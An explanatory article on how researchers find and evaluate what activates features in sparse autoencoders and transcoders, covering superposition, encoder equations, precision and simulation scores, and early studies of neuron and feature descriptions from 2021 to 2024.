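# Finding what activates features in sparse autoencoders and transcoders

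## Sparse features and what it means for an input to activate one

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks trained on the internal activity of a large language model. Each one breaks that activity into thousands or millions of learned units, called features, only a few of which are active at any point in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use features to describe what a model represents. If a feature is active wherever a text discusses tax law, its activity is a sign that the model represents tax law at that point. Training produces each feature as a list of numbers with an index but no label, so a person, or more often another language model, has to find out which inputs activate it.

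### Tokens, layers and neurons

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

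A layer typically does two things in turn. Its attention heads copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, simplified here, the two steps are:

x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre, earlier tokens)

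x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The MLP consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An MLP layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

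### From neurons to learned dictionaries

Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many others are polysemantic, which means that they activate on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so we can infer very little about a text from knowing that this neuron is active.

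The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) set out and tested on small networks. On this hypothesis, a network gives each property of its input its own direction in the space of neuron activations, which lets it represent more properties than it has neurons. An n-dimensional space has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active property looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays low if the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

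One of the miniature networks had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, a network with more properties than neurons cannot give each property its own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

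Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron activates only in the first context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron activates in two of the contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. There is also a dispute about how poorly neurons work in practice, as the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", suggests.

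If the meaningful units are directions, and there are more directions than neurons, researchers need a way to recover those directions. Dictionary learning, an older technique for this kind of problem, rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a model with 512 MLP neurons. By 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

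Any given learned feature may or may not match a property that the model itself uses. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) therefore call the learned units "latents" in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, and keep "feature" for the properties themselves. Most papers use "feature" for both.

### The two networks and their equations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a transcoder have the same basic form. Each takes a vector x from the language model and computes

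z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is a long list with one entry per feature, and most of its entries are zero. Row i of the matrix W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, and column i of W_dec is its decoder vector. The encoder vector and the bias b_enc determine how strongly the feature activates. The network then scales the decoder vector by that amount and adds it to the output. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

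loss = ‖target − output‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, in the early versions, is the sum of the activations. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the network gives up to keep few features active.

SAEs and transcoders "differ only in their training objective", as Dunefsky and colleagues write. An SAE is trained to reproduce its input vector x. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and is trained to predict that layer's output, so it serves as a sparse stand-in for the layer's computation. Skip transcoders also add a direct linear path from input to output.

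The decoder plays no part in whether a feature activates on a given input, so a fair comparison of SAEs and transcoders has to consider what their encoders take as input. Many SAEs encode the residual stream or an MLP's output, while a transcoder encodes the MLP's input. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared the interpretability of the two, they used SAEs trained on MLP inputs so that both sets of encoder vectors would be in the same space. The training target still affects activation indirectly, since it shapes which encoder vectors the network learns.

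### When a feature is active

Suppose x has two dimensions, and one feature has the encoder vector (1, −0.5) and the bias −0.6. For the input (1, 0.2), the sum is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.3. This is positive, so the feature activates with strength 0.3. For the input (0.5, 0.4), the sum is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.3. ReLU turns this into zero, so the feature stays off. If the decoder vector is (0.2, 0.9), the feature adds 0.3 times that vector, or (0.06, 0.27), to the output for the first input. A different decoder vector would change this contribution but not the activation strength of 0.3.

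The inputs that activate this feature all lie on one side of the line x₁ − 0.5x₂ = 0.6. With more dimensions, the line becomes a flat boundary, and every ReLU feature is active on only one side of such a boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) calls the region where a feature is active its "receptive field".

Later designs replace ReLU with other activation functions. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z for each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features and makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned positive threshold, sets any value below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

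Both changes affect which inputs count as activating. In the example, a JumpReLU threshold of 0.4 would switch the feature off for the input (1, 0.2). So would TopK with k = 1, if another feature scored 0.5 on that input. Under TopK, a feature's activity therefore depends on other features' scores as well as its own encoder vector. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the region of inputs that activate a feature can split into several separate pieces. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a compromise in which features compete across a whole batch of tokens during training, but a fixed threshold applies after training.

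A threshold can remove weak false activations without shrinking the activations above it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, describes a feature whose sum is high when the property is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent. Plain ReLU keeps those small positive values as false positives. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also understate every genuine activation. A description of what activates a feature can therefore look right or wrong depending on whether weak activations count.

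### A token in its context

The activation condition of a feature is the set of tokens in context on which its activation is above zero, or above a stated threshold. Context matters because an SAE or transcoder takes x from the middle of a model, where attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector.

In the two-dimensional example, a word whose vector on its own is (1, 0.2) activates the feature. If attention adds (0, 0.7) because of something earlier in the sentence, the vector becomes (1, 0.9) and the sum falls to 1 − 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.05, so the same word no longer activates the feature.

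A feature can also be active before the word that best describes it appears. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models from the Qwen-3 family the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, transcoder features for "accountant" were active at the token "is", and the model then predicted "an" rather than "a". A search of the input for the word "accountant" would find nothing. When the researchers set such planning features to zero, the models did worse on the examples that called for "an".

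Some features nearly follow a rule about a single token, and Dunefsky and colleagues call these "context-free". They are probably more common in early layers, where attention has had less opportunity to act. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) notes that the most common representations in later layers are likely to involve prior tokens. Even a context-free feature may not correspond to a word. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in a model that often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature typically activated only on the second.

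An activation condition also doesn't have to match any category that people have a name for. Zhang and colleagues treat the condition as a set of inputs and compare it with the set of inputs that fit a human concept. The two sets differ when some inputs that fit the concept don't activate the feature, or when some inputs outside the concept do. On this view, polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary, since a feature that seems to cover two unrelated topics has a single, well-defined activation condition that English has no word for.

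### Association, cause and effect

"What does this feature respond to?" can mean several things, and the evidence that answers one version may leave the others untouched.

The easiest question to answer is which texts in a corpus a feature is active on. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records where the feature is active and looks for what those places share. This establishes only an association, because texts about the same topic also share vocabulary, format and style, and any of these could be activating the feature.

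To learn what in the input causes a feature to activate, a researcher has to change the input and measure how the activation changes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features that had been selected by contrast as candidates for representing reasoning. Across 22 configurations, most candidates were highly sensitive to the insertion of a few associated tokens. For the remaining features, the study produced targeted counterexamples in which activation did not match the presence of reasoning. The original correlation between the features and reasoning was real, but it was poor evidence that the features tracked reasoning.

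Once active, a feature affects the model through its decoder vector, and this effect can differ in meaning from the input that activates the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features on how well they capture patterns in the input and on how clearly they affect the output, and found that features rarely score high on both. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 215 SAE features from the Gemma 2 2B model that had well-supported descriptions of both their triggers and their effects. The two meanings differed for 70.7 percent of these features. They were usually still clearly related, as with a feature that activates on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In a minority of cases the researchers could establish no link, as with a feature that activates on "progress" and related forms and promotes British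 usages such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A language model helped sort the features and the researchers reviewed the results, so the exact percentage depends on their judgement of what counts as the same meaning. Still, the two differ often enough that it is risky to infer a feature's triggers from its effects, or the reverse.

### Measuring the fit of a description

A description is a short text stating what activates a feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat descriptions as hypotheses in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They consider a description weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and ask that it also predict which unseen examples activate the feature and which don't.

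A description's precision is the share of its predicted activations that are real, and its recall is the share of real activations that it predicts. Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". If a corpus contains 1,000 uses of "stop", 50 of them in those phrases, the description "the word stop" has 100 percent recall because it predicts all 50 real activations, but only 5 percent precision because the other 950 predictions are wrong.

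The older literature uses different terms. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the context is usually present when the feature is on, and "sensitivity" to mean that the feature is usually on when the context is present. If the context is used to predict whether the feature is on, their specificity corresponds to recall and their sensitivity to precision.

Correlation takes activation strength into account by comparing the predicted activation with the true one at each token. It equals 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A description can name all the right tokens and still score poorly if it doesn't indicate which ones activate the feature strongly.

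AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen activating example scores higher than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how rare the feature is, so it can make a description of a rare feature look better than it is. If a feature is active on 100 out of 100,000 tokens, and a description correctly flags 90 of those 100 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, the AUROC is 0.945. But there are 999 false alarms, so precision is only about 8 percent.

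## Describing neurons from their top examples, 2021 to 2023

Methods for describing sparse features grew out of methods for describing neurons. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers ran the model over a body of text, sorted the passages by how strongly the neuron activated, and read the top ones. These top examples are easy to collect and often share an obvious theme, but they are a small and unusual part of the text that activates the neuron, so the theme may not hold for the rest.

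### How a neuron's meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how describing neurons from their top examples can go wrong. BERT is an older language model from Google that turns text into vectors rather than continuing it. The "neurons" in this study were the numbers in the final-layer vector of a special token that BERT adds to each input. Later studies examined MLP neurons instead, but the researchers interpreted these neurons in the same way, by collecting the sentences with the highest values for each neuron and looking for what those sentences had in common.

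A neuron's top examples could make it appear to encode one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex. These examples could also show different patterns in different datasets, so the neuron's apparent meaning depended on which text the researchers had used. The same illusion arose for linear combinations of neurons, which matters for sparse features because an encoder vector is also a direction in a model's activation space.

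Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences tend to have similar vectors, so the sentences that lie farthest along almost any direction will probably resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents what they have in common. The other cause is that a typical corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

The choice of corpus can change the description. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 if a sentence mentions a place, plus 2 if it quotes someone. In a travel guide with no quotations, the top examples all mention places. In a set of interviews that never mention places, they are all quotations. In a newspaper that contains both, they are quotations that mention places. Each corpus suggests a different description, and none of the three describes the neuron correctly.

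A mixed corpus is a partial remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because its examples come from the Pile, a large collection of varied datasets, and each neuron's examples span at least two of them. The paper concedes that the problem could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Mixing sources also doesn't show what activates a neuron moderately or weakly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) therefore tries to describe the whole range of activations, and cites work in which researchers easily manipulated descriptions based only on the top activations. Human ratings often ignored weaker activations too. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies asked people only whether a description matched the most strongly activating inputs.

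### Descriptions written and scored by GPT-4

Reading examples by hand is also slow. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the work and applied their method to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the OpenAI team's procedure. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts that contained the highest activations. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each paired with its activation, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. Each description is therefore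 based on less than 0.01 percent of the sampled text.

The team then used GPT-4 again to test the description, in a step they called simulation. They gave GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, but not the neuron's real activations, and had it predict the activation on each token. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives the example of a neuron in the fifth layer that GPT-4 described as activating on citations. The neuron's real activations on a passage that cites the Testament of Moses matched the description.

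The simulation score is the correlation between the true and simulated activations over all tokens in the test excerpts. If a is the true activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (s − s̄)² )

The score depends on the relative sizes of the predictions, so doubling every simulated activation would leave it unchanged.

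Suppose a neuron's true activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 6), and the simulation gives (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). The averages are 2.8 and 2. The numerator is 52, and the two sums of squares are 60.8 and 80, so the score is 52 / √4,864, or about 0.75. That is high for a description that misses one of the neuron's two triggers. If the missed token had activated at 2 instead of 6, the score would have been 0.97, even though recall would still have been only 50 percent.

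The score depends on the choice of test excerpts as well as the formula. Most neurons activate rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team therefore also computed a "top-and-random" score, which combines strongly activating excerpts with random ones. The published scores for individual neurons come from ten excerpts, five of each kind.

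### Most descriptions scored poorly

OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, gives an average score of about 0.15. Scores fell in deeper layers. They also fell in larger models, which was discouraging because the technique was meant to help people inspect the most capable models.

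Even this low average may overstate the quality of the descriptions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) compared GPT-4's simulations of 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, which averaged 0.160, with predictions that ignored the descriptions. Assigning every token in an excerpt that excerpt's true average activation scored 0.288. This is a ceiling, because a realistic predictor would not know the true averages. A rule based only on the order of excerpts in the released files, which list the five top excerpts first, scored 0.227. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat optimistic. Still, for a typical neuron, distinguishing top excerpts from random ones scored higher than GPT-4 did with a description of the neuron.

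A low score may mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad description, that it simulated a good one badly, or that no short description fits the neuron. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might be highly polysemantic, or might represent a single concept that people have no word for.

Human contractors also wrote descriptions, and theirs were better than GPT-4's, so GPT-4 missed some things that a person could find. But Pichat and colleagues report that the human descriptions also got low scores, so GPT-4's writing cannot be the only cause.

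The format of the prompt does not explain much either. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of token-activation pairs with ordinary text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. When GPT-4 wrote them, the score was about 0.12 with either prompt. These scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Lee and colleagues simulated activations with a version of GPT-3.5.

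OpenAI found ways to raise the scores. In one, GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own description, then revised the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. This goes beyond reading the top examples by testing the description on inputs chosen to prove it wrong, and later methods for sparse features adopted the idea. Larger explainer models also wrote better descriptions, and training the subject model with a different activation function made its neurons easier to describe. The whole procedure took a great deal of computing, but *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced scores that need less.

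OpenAI described most of the neurons that scored well as "not very interesting". Many of the more interesting neurons depended on context. The team found one that activates on "together" only after "get", another that activates on "had" in descriptions of how things might have been different, and a third that activates when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in "1, 2, 3, 5". To find neurons like these, the researchers calculated each neuron's average activation on each token and looked for neurons whose behaviour these averages did not capture.

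GPT-4 often missed such conditions and wrote descriptions that were too broad. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, first noticed this and also found a neuron for the phrase "don't stop". Simulation barely penalises this mistake. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a simulator given too broad a description could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

### An audit of the highest-scoring descriptions

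In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether the 1,000 or so best descriptions were as safe to use as they seemed. They counted about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6 percent, and sampled 300 of them.

The researchers treated each neuron's description as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the description and on no other text. To test whether the neuron activates on all fitting text, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence containing each one. To test whether it activates on other text, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent valid.

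The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The neuron stayed off for about a third of the text that matched its description, and about half of the activations in the test were on text that didn't match. When descriptions were paired with random neurons, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. So the descriptions carry information about their neurons, but far less than one would expect from a score of 0.8.

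Some of the errors suggest what the neuron is responding to. GPT-4 described one neuron as activating on days of the week, but the neuron also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tends not to activate on days of the week that don't follow "on". It seems to respond more to a grammatical pattern than to a topic. Another description read "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", yet the neuron responded about as strongly to words like "drastic" and "enormous". When Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions with missed activations, they found at least six in which the neuron also responded to opposites. Most of the missed activations, though, were on text that had no clear connection to the description but formed a coherent concept of its own, which is the kind of error polysemantic neurons would produce.

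Other errors may come from the wording of the descriptions. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say what counts as, for example, "related to pizza". It is also unclear whether the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that the neuron activates on a question mark. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, but they doubt that ordinary language is precise enough to describe neurons and suggest that a programming language might work better.

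The exact figures depend on the test setup. The researchers counted any activation above zero, so a neuron with one strong trigger and many weak ones would have low recall even if the description identified the strong trigger. The test sentences were a constructed mixture, so 0.64 and 0.50 are not error rates for ordinary text.

### Why a high score allows so many errors

Precision and the simulation score can disagree because they depend on different samples. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score can reflect this error only if "2001" appears in the test excerpts. The five top excerpts were chosen because they activate the neuron, so "2001" would have to appear in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is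 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score. A test that draws examples from the description would include "2001" in about half of them, and would measure a precision of 0.5.

Missed triggers go undetected for a similar reason. If a neuron responds strongly to one kind of text and weakly to another, the strong kind fills both the five excerpts used to write the description and the five top excerpts in the test. The weak kind appears only if a random excerpt contains it. Even then, the score may fall only slightly. In the worked example, missing an activation of 2 lowered it only to 0.97.

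Both results can be correct, because OpenAI claimed only that a score of 0.8 means the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". It also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Among the 300 neurons in the audit, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help to pick out the more accurate descriptions. But all of these neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

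### From activation to causal effect

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses these neurons to represent the concepts in their descriptions. They copied neuron activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose some neurons represent the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is". Replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024.

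The researchers built tasks of this kind for common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover 27 percent of the descriptions. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, then replaced the activations of a growing share of them, starting with the highest-ranked. On most tasks, this changed the model's answers about as often as doing the same to randomly chosen neurons. Only the neurons described as responding to numbers had a larger effect than random ones.

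Ranking neurons by how closely their actual activations followed the concept worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons on this ranking accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect. The neurons therefore did have causal effects, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to them. The comparison slightly favours the activation-based ranking, because it used activations on the test inputs themselves. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour.

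A weak causal effect doesn't prove that a description is wrong about what activates a neuron. OpenAI said that its descriptions covered only how neurons respond to text, and gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. That description would fit whether the neuron helped the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

Bills and colleagues had used a causal test of their own, which they called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions for the next token moved. As Atkinson and Feucht present it, the formula is

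ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the neuron's average activation scores 0. The OpenAI team found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this ablation score, which takes more compute. This is compatible with the results of Huang and colleagues, because ablation scoring checks whether the simulated activations preserve the neuron's effect, whatever that effect is, while swapping activations between prompts checks whether the neuron carries the particular concept named in the description.

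### Directions in place of neurons

Huang and colleagues concluded that individual neurons may not be the best unit to describe, though some work from 2026 disputes this. The OpenAI team had already tried describing directions in activation space instead. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe and simulate it, and then adjusted the direction to match the simulation more closely. After several rounds, the directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer.

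The procedure changed each direction to raise its score, so this result shows only that high-scoring directions exist. The model may not use them. Sparse autoencoders also learn directions, but their training does not use descriptions. Researchers could therefore use the simulation score to compare the learned features with neurons, though the score still had the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues found.

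## First tests of what activates sparse autoencoder features, 2023 to 2024

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers thousands of new directions to describe, and the simulation score was an obvious way to test the descriptions. But that score needs one language model to write a description and another to apply it, so either model may be responsible for a low score. Some researchers in early work on SAE features therefore looked for tests with fewer steps. The simplest case is a feature whose trigger an ordinary program can recognise.

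### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained their main dictionary of 4,096 features on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. One feature activates on text in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages that use the Arabic script. A program can identify this script without understanding the text, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, reserves certain ranges of numbers for the script.

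The researchers turned this into a score, which they call a proxy:

proxy = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

Here s is a short string that ends at the token being tested. P(s) is the string's probability across all the training data, and P(s | context) is its probability in the kind of text the feature is hypothesised to respond to. A positive score means the string is more likely in that kind of text than elsewhere. Because earlier tokens can contribute to a feature's activation, the researchers tried strings of different lengths ending at the same token and kept the highest score.

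For Arabic script, Bayes' rule simplifies the ratio:

P(s | Arabic) / P(s) = P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)

The researchers set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any character is not. If P(Arabic) is 0.0013, an entirely Arabic string scores log(1 / 0.0013), or about 6.6, and a string containing a Latin letter scores about −16. For tokens that hold only part of a character, the researchers sampled real occurrences and used the share that belonged to Arabic script.

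The test requires only counting, so no person or language model has to judge whether a passage fits the description. It also takes little compute to run on millions of tokens and applies the same standard to strong and weak activations.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises with activation strength, from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when the activation is above 5.

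The description "Arabic script" therefore has a recall of 81 percent, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity. But the feature does not activate on all Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not activate on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature was active on exactly those five. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character in two, the main feature typically does not activate on the first token, and a different feature does. These gaps lower the description's precision, which the researchers call sensitivity. "Arabic script" describes the group of features well, but it predicts too many activations for any one of them.

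Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy, a measure that reflects both kinds of error. The researchers set negative proxy scores to zero before calculating it. The feature does not seem to be an accident of one training run. A dictionary trained on a second transformer, with different initial random weights, contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original feature's.

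### When the feature and the proxy disagree

The researchers built similar proxies for three other features. They modelled DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. They modelled base64, a way of writing binary data as text, as a random string drawn from its 64 permitted characters. For Hebrew, as for Arabic, they used the script's Unicode ranges.

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | A source of disagreement |
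|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The proxy misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover "al-" and the first parts of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first parts of split characters |
| Base64 strings | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

A low correlation can therefore result from a poor proxy. For example, the DNA proxy rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space, although the text is clearly a DNA sequence and the feature is active on it. The researchers inspected examples where the DNA feature and its proxy disagreed, and found that the feature was right in all but two. This reintroduced human judgement into the test, but only for the disputed examples.

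Bricken and colleagues emphasized specificity over sensitivity because they were mainly concerned with polysemanticity. If a high share of a feature's activations are on Arabic text, the feature is not polysemantic, even if it misses some Arabic text. But sensitivity matters just as much as specificity to someone who wants to use the feature to find Arabic text.

The researchers also say they "cherry-picked" these features because they were easy to analyse. It would be hard to write a proxy for a feature that activates on text about fantasy games, for example. The four proxies show that an SAE can learn features with clear triggers, but not how common such features are.

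### Ratings of ordinary features

To compare typical features with neurons, Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team, Adam Jermyn, rate a random sample of both without knowing which were which. They divided each feature's or neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from every interval, not just the highest.

Jermyn formed an interpretation from all the intervals together, then scored each interval out of 14. The score covered confidence in the interpretation (3 points), how well it fitted the activating tokens (5) and the output tokens that the feature promotes (3), and how specific it was (3). Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but it rests on one person's judgement, and part of the score concerns what a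 feature does to the output rather than what activates it.

For a larger sample, the team adapted OpenAI's automated method. They gave 49 short examples for each feature to Anthropic's Claude 2, which wrote a description. In a separate session, Claude 2 used the description to predict activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The score was the Spearman correlation between the true and predicted activations, which compares their rank order.

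The choice of examples fixed two weaknesses of the earlier simulation score. The test examples came from the whole activation range, so a description that fitted only the strongest activations would lose points. Twenty of the 60 examples contained the feature's top tokens in other contexts. If a feature activates on "the" only in texts about machine learning, these examples contain "the" in other texts, where the description "the word the" wrongly predicts activation. Features again scored significantly higher than neurons.

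These scores may overstate how well the descriptions work on ordinary text, which contains far fewer activations than the test does. When the team weighted the examples to match real frequencies, many features scored close to zero. For a rare feature, a description can do well on a balanced test and still produce mostly false alarms on ordinary text.

The other reason comes from a control experiment. The team shuffled the trained transformer's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. On the automated test, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's features activated on a single token wherever it appeared, a pattern that is very easy to describe and predict. Among features not tied to a single token, those from the real model scored higher, and human ratings also favoured the real model.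 A high automated score shows that a feature's activations are easy to predict, which is possible even when the model has learned nothing.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reached a similar result on deeper models at about the same time. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored the features by closely following OpenAI's method, but simulated activations with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.

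The researchers compared 150 SAE features with 150 directions from each of four other sources: the residual stream's own dimensions, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA). SAE features had the highest average scores in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA directions, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later features may be more complex and easier to explain by their effect on the output.

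The features scored better than other directions, but some of their descriptions were still poor. The paper lists the first five features in one dictionary, in arbitrary order, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The negative score belonged to "actions performed by a subject or object", which could apply to most sentences. The procedure also skipped any feature active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 sampled passages, so the averages exclude the rarest features.

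For a few features, Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler check. They counted the tokens that activated a feature at each level of activation. One feature activated mostly on apostrophes, especially at high activations, and its weaker activations included other punctuation. This method needs no language model, but it works only for features that activate on a small set of tokens. It also counts only tokens that activate the feature, so it cannot show which apostrophes fail to activate it. The researchers found separate features for the apostrophe in words like "I'll" and in words like "don't".

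### Abstract features in a commercial model

Larger models made the proxy method harder to use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Many features seemed to represent abstract ideas, which no list of characters can identify.

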